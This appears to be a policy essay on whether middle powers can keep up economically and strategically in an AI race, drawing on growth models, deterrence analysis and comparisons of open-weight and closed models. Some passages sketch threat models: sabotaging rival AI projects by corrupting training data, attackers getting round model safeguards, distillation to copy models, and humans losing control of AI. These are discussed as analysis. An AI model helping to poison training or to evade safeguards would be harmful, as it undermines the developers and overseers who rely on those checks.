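So far, AI has raised American output mainly by raising demand, through a stock-market boom and spending on data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that by the third quarter of 2026 the data-centre spending alone had raised output by only about 0.3 percent, and the boom and the spending together by about 0.6 percent. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity as well, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, also find small effects and think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI.

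Spending on data centres and the equipment in them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of American output, but it adds little to that output because the United States imports most of the equipment. Furman assumes that imports account for three quarters of the extra investment and close to 90 percent of the part spent on computers. Much of the immediate gain therefore goes to the countries that make chips, memory and servers, including some middle powers.

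*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that the investment will average about 3.6 percent of American output a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's canals, railways or electrification took. It also projects that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. In the growth models, the output of existing machines pays for new ones, but in the American economy lenders and outside investors are paying for a growing part of them because they expect the output to come later. They may be right, but this pattern of financing could also end in a crash.

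Weak growth figures today do not rule out explosive growth later. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, an economy that will one day automate everything and one that will always need some human work look the same for 75 years. A government that waits for an unmistakable rise in growth could therefore wait a long time and then have little warning.

### A delay or a slower growth rate

A user country that follows the builder's growth path one year later stays poorer by a fixed proportion. That gap is about 2 percent if both grow by 2 percent a year, and about 23 percent if explosive growth raises both rates to 30 percent. If the builder grows by 30 percent a year and the user by only 10 percent, the builder's income becomes a larger multiple of the user's every year.

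| Years since the two were equal | Builder's income ÷ user's, with a one-year delay at 30% growth | Builder's income ÷ user's, growing at 30% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 28 |

For the first year and a half, the delay looks like the worse problem. Even the slower-growing user is 2.6 times as rich after ten years, growing about as fast as China did while it was catching up. Whether its position is bad depends on how much relative income matters, which is partly a question about power.

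Models of how technology spreads mostly produce a delay. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) includes an equation for a country that imports its AI, in which the country's technology closes part of its gap with the world frontier each year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint between two rival builders, uses the same idea for the one that is behind, which also does research of its own. If the frontier grows at a steady rate g and a user with no research of its own closes the gap at a rate ρ, the user's technology settles at a fixed fraction of the frontier's:

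ρ ÷ (ρ + g)

From then on it grows exactly as fast as the frontier. With ρ at 0.5, the user settles at 96 percent of the frontier if growth is 2 percent a year, but at only 66 percent if growth is 30 percent. (The formula uses continuous rates, so 30 percent a year counts as 0.26.)

If better institutions double the speed of catching up, the user rises from 96 to 98 percent of the frontier at 2 percent growth, a barely noticeable gain. At 30 percent growth, it rises from 66 to 79 percent, a gain of about a fifth. Explosive growth therefore makes fast adoption more valuable, as long as the country can still get the technology. Expecting explosive growth is no reason to think adoption is a waste of effort, though there may be good reasons to think it insufficient.

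The equations assume that a user can always keep closing the gap. If a supplier cuts off access and the user has no other way to learn, ρ falls to zero and the user stops catching up.

Accelerating growth leaves users further behind even when they keep their access, because the same delay means missing more growth. Suppose the builder's output is inversely proportional to the number of years left before some date, the simplest form of growth that ends in a singularity. A user one year behind is 9 percent poorer than the builder when the builder has ten years left, a third poorer when it has two, and half as rich when it has one.

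The follower would close most of the gap once growth slows, and when growth is back at 2 percent, a one-year delay would again leave it about 2 percent behind. A delay leaves a country permanently behind only if the leader uses its temporary advantage to take something the follower can't later recover, such as scarce resources or military dominance.

### Could one country reach 99 percent of world output?

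Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts in a newsletter post that superintelligence will make the United States economically dominant, with, for example, 99 percent of world output. It expects that, by default, middle powers "will be left in the dust". Tom Davidson, who also worked on the simulation of automated research above, set out the economic argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the largest economy grows fastest and its share of the world total keeps rising.

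The United States now produces about a quarter of world output, a ratio of 1 to 3 with the rest of the world. To produce 99 percent of world output, it would have to raise that ratio to 99 to 1, a factor of 297. If the United States grows by 30 percent a year and the rest of the world by 10 percent, this takes about 34 years, though the American share reaches 64 percent after ten years and 90 percent after twenty. If American output doubles every year while the rest of the world still grows by 10 percent, it takes nine and a half years.

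Both routes require an enormous expansion. After 34 years of 30 percent growth, American output alone would be about 1,900 times today's world output, or about 180 times on the faster route. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, without efficiency gains, the Earth has room for roughly 100 times today's output if land is the limit and 1,000 times if energy is. Efficiency would surely improve greatly, so these are not firm ceilings. But a lead of a few months would not bring a country to 99 percent, and Davidson relies partly on a separate argument about seizing solar energy in space.

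One of Davidson's objections to the basic argument concerns trade. Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so if the United States stopped trading, the other three quarters of the world economy could outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world without trade. Davidson thinks it plausible that the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, since a 25 percent share can't rise eightfold. The comparison shows only what might happen.

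A leader would also need things it can't make. No country produces advanced chips by itself, and Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would make up that loss in under two years, so a determined leader might accept it. The loss would deter most governments at today's growth rates, but less so as growth speeds up.

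Davidson finds the objection that technology spreads fairly convincing. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover. A customer who buys a robot can take it apart, and American companies would be competing to sell robots abroad. To stop this, the government would have to forbid many profitable sales. England tried something similar from the 1780s to the 1840s, when it banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway, and Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the bans did not meaningfully slow the spread of industry.

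Secrets might be easier to keep if AI does the research. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that no human researcher would then know anything worth leaking, and no human spy could join the team. With a head start of years, or perhaps months, even a small country might outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or embargoed it. This argument is good for research methods but much less persuasive for robots, drugs and other products, which have to be released before they earn any money.

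Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc in which the United States and its allies keep advanced AI from authoritarian countries. Japan or Canada might well be in such a bloc, so the danger for an ally is mainly that it gets left out. Even members might not stay safe, because if a bloc with 51 percent of the world economy can outgrow the other 49 percent, a majority within the bloc can later do the same to the remaining members. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could prevent this, but a member government would have to trust them while its own bargaining power was shrinking.

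### Who receives the gains

The newsletter post that predicts American dominance also gives reasons it might not happen, as long as middle powers keep their access to frontier AI. To produce much, AI also needs inputs such as factories, physical labour, expertise and supplier relationships, most of which are outside the United States. Forethought therefore expects most of the value that AI adds to arise abroad. Competition between AI companies could also leave much of that value with their customers, in line with Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value they create.

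Davidson gives the example of an American AI that tells workers in Germany how to make robots with the machines they already have. If only one company sells such an AI, it can charge nearly as much as the advice is worth. If several compete, the German firms may keep most of the gain. Either way, the robots are in Germany and can build more robots there, so the next generation of machines also starts out spread across the world.

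The weak links that slow growth also determine who earns the income from it. As long as an economy needs skilled workers and experienced suppliers, they earn part of its income. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline simulations, owners of capital receive a steady 37 percent of income and workers receive the rest. If machines eventually do everything, the owners' share rises to 100 percent. A middle power's workers and know-how therefore protect it best when growth is moderate. Growth is most likely to explode in a fully automated economy, where know-how earns nothing and a country's income depends on which machines its people own.

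Payments to foreign suppliers would also do more harm in that economy. In the earlier example of a country that buys all its AI, fees take a slice of a limited gain. In the Y = AK model, they reduce the money that residents have left to invest, and so lower the growth rate of everything they own. With the figures used above for growth of 30 percent, the effects are as follows:

- If suppliers take 2 percent of output, residents' wealth grows by about 29 percent a year, and the loss is minor.
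- If they take 20 percent, it grows by 23 percent. After ten years a builder growing at 30 percent is about 1.7 times as rich as the user, having started equal.
- If they take 57 percent, it grows by 10 percent, and the builder is 5.3 times as rich.

So a country could have uninterrupted access to AI, adopt it as fast as anyone, and still grow more slowly than the builders because of what it pays them. The size of the effect depends on competition between suppliers. The problem might not show up in the country's GDP for a while, because foreign companies could reinvest their fees in local factories. GDP would then grow quickly, but a rising share of the profits would belong to people elsewhere. Davidson asks whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's physical capital this way, and leaves the question open.

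Aghion and colleagues suggest another way the gap between countries could widen. If AI can imitate new technology almost instantly, countries that can afford the best AI will catch up at once, while those that can't will still have to learn the technology themselves. Middle powers are rich enough to be in the first group. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which measures use of Anthropic's Claude models, puts use in Singapore at 4.6 times the level expected for its population and use in Canada at 2.9 times. The report warns that AI could reverse the recent tendency of poorer countries to catch up with richer ones, which is a serious worry for India but much less of one for Canada.

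Leicht and Ball base their case for middle powers on a related advantage, their working institutions. Transforming those institutions raises ρ in the diffusion equation, which helps most when growth is fast. But the questions they leave for further work are mostly about access and income: what arrangements could guarantee a country's access to imported AI, and where in the world economy it could occupy a bottleneck valuable enough to protect its finances. Not every middle power has a weak link that others have to pay for, as the Dutch do with their chip-making machines.

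They also ask how governments will support their citizens once AI moves revenue from wages to capital and from the countries that use AI to those that build it. Most governments depend heavily on taxing wages. A government that reformed its hospitals and ministries faster than any other could still see the wages it taxes shrink and the profits that replace them go to another country.

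## Decisive strategic advantage and the security of countries that do not build

A country whose profits go abroad still governs itself and can change its taxes or bargain for better terms. It could lose even that freedom if a frontier builder gained a decisive strategic advantage. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination.

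Some impressive leads fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had the world's largest economy throughout the Cold War but could not dictate to the Soviet Union. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* models how a temporary lead in AGI might become lasting economic dominance, but even a dominant economy could face rivals with nuclear weapons. A military edge may not last. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh, as the political scientist James Fearon notes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), but other armies can also buy drones. Even a monopoly on a powerful weapon may not be enough, since the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

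*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but those with nuclear weapons could still retaliate. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear nuclear retaliation either. This is close to what Bostrom meant by a decisive strategic advantage. The difference matters less to countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Canada, because subnuclear dominance would be enough to put them at the leading state's mercy unless a nuclear ally protected them.

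### The steps of the argument

The argument that AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage usually runs like this:

1. AI automates AI research.
2. A small lead therefore becomes a large one.
3. The leader turns its lead into usable military or cyber power.
4. Rivals cannot respond in time.
5. The leader's dominance lasts.

If each step has a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has about a 17 percent chance of being right. At 90 percent per step, the chance is 59 percent. Even 17 percent would be alarming for an outcome this bad, and a middle power could still suffer a good deal if only some of the steps held.

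### Automated research and the size of a lead

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. A company running 10,000 copies would have the equivalent of a million researchers. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into one year, and each generation of AI would help design the next.

A million AI researchers might bring only a tenfold speedup because they would have to share the same chips. If half of a project's time goes into thinking and programming and the other half into waiting for experiments to run, doing the thinking and programming instantly would only double the pace. To reach ten times the pace, the AI researchers would also have to cut the waiting by at least four fifths, by learning as much from far fewer or smaller experiments. They might manage that, since better researchers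 waste fewer experiments, but adding more copies would not be enough.

Nobody has yet seen a tenfold speedup, so much of the evidence is expert opinion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues also think that AI already does so much AI engineering that this may be an early stage of the loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Kapoor and colleagues found evidence against this in their first tests, where AI agents failed at open-ended AI research, but the result applies only to the agents they tested.

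Faster research would not necessarily lengthen the leader's head start. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper from late 2025, says that once AI has automated most of AI research, the leader's advantage "can only grow", which seems too strong. At ten times today's pace, a six-month lead would cover five years' worth of today's progress without becoming any longer. For the lead to lengthen, something has to slow the follower in particular. For example, the leader might keep its best models for its own researchers or use its revenue to buy more chips.

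Followers can also steal AI models. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, writes that frontier companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers. He therefore expects other countries to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power. That limit is serious for most countries. If an American company runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, a thief with a twentieth of the chips can run 500. Theft might keep China competitive, but it would help Canada much less because Canada has less computing power.

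Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect gradual progress to spread across borders, much as the general-purpose technologies Ding studied did. They think AI would probably give a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish how capable AI becomes from how easily others can copy it. AI could transform the world and still give its first builder only a brief advantage.

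### From better AI to military power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential version of the military argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). A country can fall behind in one or two technologies, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, and still keep the balance of power, but Aschenbrenner thought it could not if it fell behind in superintelligence. The reason, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, is that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation at once.

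*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, concludes, however, that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. The state would still have to find tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases it might fail to turn the technology into power. Fearon gives the example of an AI that invents an extraordinary drone swarm. Someone would still have to set up factories to make the drones, and the armed forces would have to learn to use them. Both would involve thousands of small decisions by people who want different things.

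Fearon suggests that the most important military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient. That is a matter of adopting AI, and a middle power with a large arms industry, such as South Korea, might do it well.

The leader in AI could use a short head start for cyberattacks, because they don't need new factories. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. Fearon accepts that a country able to find every flaw in its own systems and disable an enemy's communications would gain greatly in conventional war, at least for a while, but he doesn't know whether this is realistic. He thinks that if both sides had such tools, neither could be sure its own systems would work, which might make both more cautious.

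### Nuclear deterrence

To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a leader in AI would have to destroy the rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, or stop almost every weapon fired in retaliation. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible. A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores almost simultaneously, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could also make the attack harder by using decoys or keeping missile submarines in inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

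Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 weapons and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, at least one weapon survives 63 percent of the time. Even at 99.9 percent, the attacker has about a one-in-ten risk of losing a city. A cyberattack on the rival's command system is more worrying because one flaw could disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks and send orders using random code tables printed on paper. If nobody uses a table twice, no amount of intelligence can break the code, though a spy could still steal the table.

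Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear bomb that arrives by sea or is smuggled across a border. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon judges it quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. By the same reasoning, explosive growth would not let the United States conquer China.

This is a strong objection to every method of attack described so far. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about "unknown unknowns", weapons that nobody can yet foresee. Fearon answers that if AI may do anything physics allows, there is no limit to the threats one can imagine and no way to plan for them. This is a fair point about planning, but it doesn't show that such weapons are impossible. Fearon concedes that AI able to control the minds of enemy leaders would defeat deterrence, though he thinks this fanciful.

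The objection is weakest for most middle powers. Fearon expects AI to make armies better at taking territory from countries without nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea and Canada depend on the American nuclear guarantee, which protects them from China or Russia only as long as the United States is willing to risk its own cities for them. The guarantee does not protect them from the United States. Britain has its own warheads, but its submarines carry American-made missiles.

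### Sabotage

Rivals might also stop the leader before it finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence could bribe an insider to corrupt the training data, hack the cooling system of a data centre or, as a last resort, bomb it. Moving the data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect any bid for dominance to fail.

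Their theory assumes that rivals notice the danger in time and are willing to act. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, doubts that China would necessarily try to stop the United States. Chinese leaders might prefer to let American companies make the breakthrough, steal the results and use them better. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) expects some governments to treat AI as a winner-take-all contest and others to treat it as ordinary technological competition, and calls the mixture volatile. A government that sees only ordinary competition might not understand why its data centres were a target.

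Katzke and Futerman describe a related dilemma for the leader in an AI race: rivals will keep up if they can steal its research, and will have more reason to attack if they cannot. They cite a war game about such a race in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

Sabotage might prevent world domination, but it could be very dangerous for the middle powers that supply the AI race. Katzke and Futerman list chip factories as well as data centres among the likely targets, and South Korea makes many advanced chips. A country that hosts American data centres in return for access to the models inside them would also be hosting a target. A group of middle powers whose joint frontier project came close to success would be hosting one too, and would be less able than a superpower to deter an attack.

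### Whether dominance would last

The American nuclear monopoly ended after four years, partly because Soviet spies obtained information from the Manhattan Project. The United States could have tried to prolong it by force. Even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, but no American government was willing to launch one. A decisive advantage lasts only if its holder uses it to stop others from catching up, which depends on the holder's intentions as well as its technology.

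CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first. This advice makes sense only if the United States would still have time to respond, so CNAS evidently doesn't expect the first AGI to settle the contest at once.

Still, AI could make dominance easier to maintain. Past empires needed large numbers of soldiers and officials, who could desert or rebel. AI could replace many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government impossible to remove.

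### What each analysis takes for granted

The main analyses reach different conclusions partly because they start from different assumptions.

| Analysis | What it assumes | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Superpowers can detect and sabotage each other's large AI projects | Bids for dominance end in a stand-off |
| Katzke and Futerman | Superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and states know this | Racing is more dangerous than verified restraint |
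| *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* | Progress is fast, states make no agreement to limit it, and access to the best AI outweighs everything else | One side wins, people lose control of AI, or the superpowers go to war |
| Fearon | AI obeys known physics and cannot control minds | Nuclear deterrence survives |
| CNAS | AGI exists or is about to | Power depends on how well a state applies it |

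Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, as people who want the United States to race claim, and argue that racing would then be reckless. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* reaches its grim conclusions largely because it lets one factor decide everything, and it says that outcomes are much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research. Fearon most directly tests whether better AI would lead to military domination, and finds the link weak between nuclear powers. None of the five sources gives much evidence about how fast automated research would go, though most of the argument depends on it.

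### An ally six months behind

Suppose an American company is the first to build AI that matches people, and a joint project by Japan, South Korea and Canada does the same six months later. From that point, each needs the equivalent of ten years of progress at today's pace to build AI that far surpasses people. The joint project moves at the same pace as the company, so it stays six months behind.

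| Pace of AI research compared with today | Length of takeoff | How far through takeoff the allies are when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 years | 95% |
| 2 times | 5 years | 90% |
| 10 times | 1 year | 50% |
| 40 times | 3 months | Not yet started |

In every case, the leader is six months ahead of its allies. That lead hardly matters in a ten-year takeoff, because the allies' AI is nearly as good. But in a three-month takeoff, the leader has AI far beyond human ability while the allies are still three months away from human-level AI. The allies' joint project might have cost hundreds of billions of dollars, yet it would offer very little protection when the danger was greatest.

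What the leader could do with a six-month lead depends on how quickly it could act. It could launch cyberattacks almost immediately. If a new weapon took two years to put into service, the allies would have equally good AI eighteen months before it was ready, and could work on a defence. But if AI also made weapons production ten times faster, the weapon would be ready in about two and a half months, before the allies caught up. A short takeoff is therefore most dangerous when AI speeds up manufacturing as well as research.

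A country that built nothing might be better placed than the joint project. If the company sold each new model to foreign customers three months after finishing it, a buyer would be 75 percent of the way through a one-year takeoff when the leader finished, compared with 50 percent for the allies. The buyer would keep this advantage only if the sales continued. The faster the takeoff, the more reason the American government has to stop them, and the more the company might want to keep its chips for its own research.

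### What a middle power should conclude

If all five steps hold, neither adoption nor a second-place national model can protect a middle power. A lead decisive enough to defeat China would also defeat any country with a weaker model than China's. Forethought, which takes this possibility more seriously than most, advises middle powers to build up physical industry and, if they have nuclear weapons, to make sure those weapons could survive a first attack. It does not recommend that they try to build frontier AI. Middle powers could also press for slower development, or for limits on what a superintelligence may do to other countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that whether a superpower would agree to stop depends mainly on how bad it thinks losing control of AI would be.

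Many middle powers will instead support the United States and hope that it wins. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this strategy "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if the United States wins the race, keeps control of its AI and avoids a devastating war. If each of these had a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, the strategy would work about a third of the time. Even if it worked, allies would have no recourse if the United States violated their sovereignty.

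Canada could not defeat an American invasion even today. It is safe largely because the United States gains from trade and alliance with it, and because American voters, courts and officials restrain their government. A decisive advantage in AI could weaken both protections. The United States would need trade less if its machines produced nearly everything. Katzke and Futerman also warn that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over other Americans, which would make a coup much easier. A coup could remove the domestic restraints that allies like Canada depend on.

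If a lead grows and brings real military power, but nuclear states can still deter the leader, access to frontier models and a reliable nuclear ally matter most to a country without nuclear weapons. Access matters for defence as well as growth, since a model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them before an attacker uses them. A six-month wait for the newest model could leave the country exposed for six months. A domestic model slightly behind the frontier could still find many of the same flaws, so it would be worth more in this case than if all five steps held.

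*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin School, argues that if these countries adopt American or Chinese AI, the supplier can exploit their dependence, but if they avoid it, they may fall behind economically and militarily. For a country that already relies on the United States for its defence, falling behind is probably the greater danger, unless the United States is the country it fears.

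If the argument fails early, because automated research speeds up only modestly or rivals copy it quickly, the case for adopting first stands. Middle powers hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it, according to Adam Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*. That hope would then be reasonable, for defence as well as for the economy. A country that gets good AI into its shipyards, power grids and armed forces sooner than its neighbours would be safer than one that spent the same money building a second-place model.

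## Whether a country that adopts can count on good enough AI

A country that uses AI without building it needs dependable access to the best foreign models, or substitutes that are nearly as good. The main substitutes are open-weight models, which are usually a few months behind the best closed models. Developers keep closed models on their own servers and can withdraw access to them.

### How far behind open models are

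Analysts usually express the frontier premium as a delay. They take an open model's score on a set of tests, find the first closed model that scored as well, and count the time between them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for 3 December 2026, using an index that puts old and new models on one scale. The best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and one of Anthropic's closed Claude models had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

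A downloaded model falls a day further behind each day until a better one comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights (the trained parameters). The previous version, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when it was released in the summer. A ministry that ran K3 until November would have ended up more than six months behind, about twice the delay at release.

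Other estimates range from four to ten months, and much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers general ability in its list of findings, *Open-weight models*. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also covers general ability. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) covers only cybersecurity. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

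| Source | What it measured | Delay of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability of one model, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

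The longer delay on private tests should concern adopters. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to do well on public questions. A hospital's records are more like a private test, so the hospital may find open models further behind than public rankings suggest.

All these estimates leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This omission matters a good deal to a government worried about what those companies themselves can do, but hardly at all to a Japanese exporter whose rivals can buy only released models.

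The same delay also leaves a larger capability gap when AI improves faster. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)). If the doubling time fell to three months, the same delay would mean that closed models could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long.

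### The Kimi K3 assessment

The general scores can hide a much larger gap in a particular skill. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network, where a model has to complete 32 steps of an attack in order. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the leading models achieved it for 20 flaws on average.

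The comparison somewhat exaggerates what a paying customer would gain from the American models, because the testers switched off those models' safeguards. The simulated network also had no defenders. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the 95-day delay that Raschka's general index gives for the same model. A government choosing a model for cyber defence would have learned little from its overall rank.

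The gap then narrowed quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and offered it only to trusted defenders. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai had similar strengths. Their employer, Anthropic, competes with Z.ai, but Lee and Barry's independent estimate of six to seven months is similar.

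The gap has also narrowed somewhat over the longer record. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay at four to seven months for open models released up to June 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The pattern seems to be that a closed model suddenly jumps ahead, the gap stays wide for about half a year, and then an open model closes most of it. A country relying on open models would face that wide gap for about half a year after each jump.

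### What could widen or narrow the gap

Open models could fall further behind because of cost. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht supposes that matching the frontier a few months late always costs a fixed share of what the leaders spend. If most of the revenue goes to the leaders, the followers' losses grow every year.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, give figures that show how fast a follower's budget has to rise. The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Meanwhile, better methods halve the computing needed for any given level of ability every eight months, which makes it about 2.8 times cheaper after a year. At any moment, then, copying a frontier model costs about ten times as much (3.5 × 2.8) as copying one from a year before it. A follower with a flat budget can afford 2.8 times as much each year, which buys only

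log 2.8 ÷ log 10 ≈ 0.45 years

of frontier progress. It falls about six and a half months further behind every year. Cheaper chips would slow the slide, but to keep the delay constant the follower would have to raise its spending as fast as the leaders do.

Distillation, training one model on the answers of a better one, lets a follower avoid some of this cost. Frontier developers can make it harder by vetting customers or closing accounts that seem to be used for copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results. One possible reason is that closed models refuse most requests for help with attacks, so a follower has few good answers to learn from. If that is right, distillation works well for ordinary office work but poorly for the abilities developers guard most closely.

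Developers of open models may also stop publishing them. Leicht points out that it is hard to meet revenue targets while giving away impressive models, and asks whether China would keep doing so once other countries depended on them. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai had released the weights by late September.

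However, more companies are now releasing strong open models, including Amazon, and open models have closed large gaps before. Meta's Llama 2 scored about half as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tests, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, but by December 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks open models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates lasted, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months.

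That forecast looks too optimistic. According to FutureSearch, no open model has ever held first place outright on the broad indices. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the delay grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, from about three months to four. The delay seems to vary between three and seven months, depending on the skill and the latest release, rather than steadily shrinking or growing.

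### When a few months matter

Leicht thinks middle powers have to keep up in three kinds of competition. Firms with worse AI may lose customers to firms with better AI. Governments may have to deal with a flood of regulatory filings, legal challenges and synthetic media that others produce with better models than officials have. And a country's defenders need AI as good as its attackers'.

In each case, the size of the gap matters much more if the user has to beat someone than if the user only has to reach a fixed standard. Leicht's economic example is high-frequency trading, where firms build enormous infrastructure to save microseconds because the fastest trader takes the profit. Few businesses are like that today. A hotel with a slightly worse booking assistant loses a few bookings, and its guests still care more about location. Leicht expects AI to make many more markets resemble trading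 by removing the local advantages that now protect firms. He may be right about software and research, where customers can switch easily or the first inventor gets the patent, but he gives little evidence for the rest of the economy.

The argument about governments seems weaker, because a government can change the rules of the contest. A planning office that receives thousands of AI-written objections can limit their length or require a standard form. A model from six months ago can then sort them. If the office is still overwhelmed, the more likely cause is that it has not reorganised its work, which a better model would not fix.

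The gap between leading and trailing models matters most in security. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model of eighteen months earlier. At that pace, the best model completes about 1.8 times as many steps after six months. Attackers may have the newer model, because they can steal models or get round the safeguards of those on sale, so Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing model "a floor, not parity".

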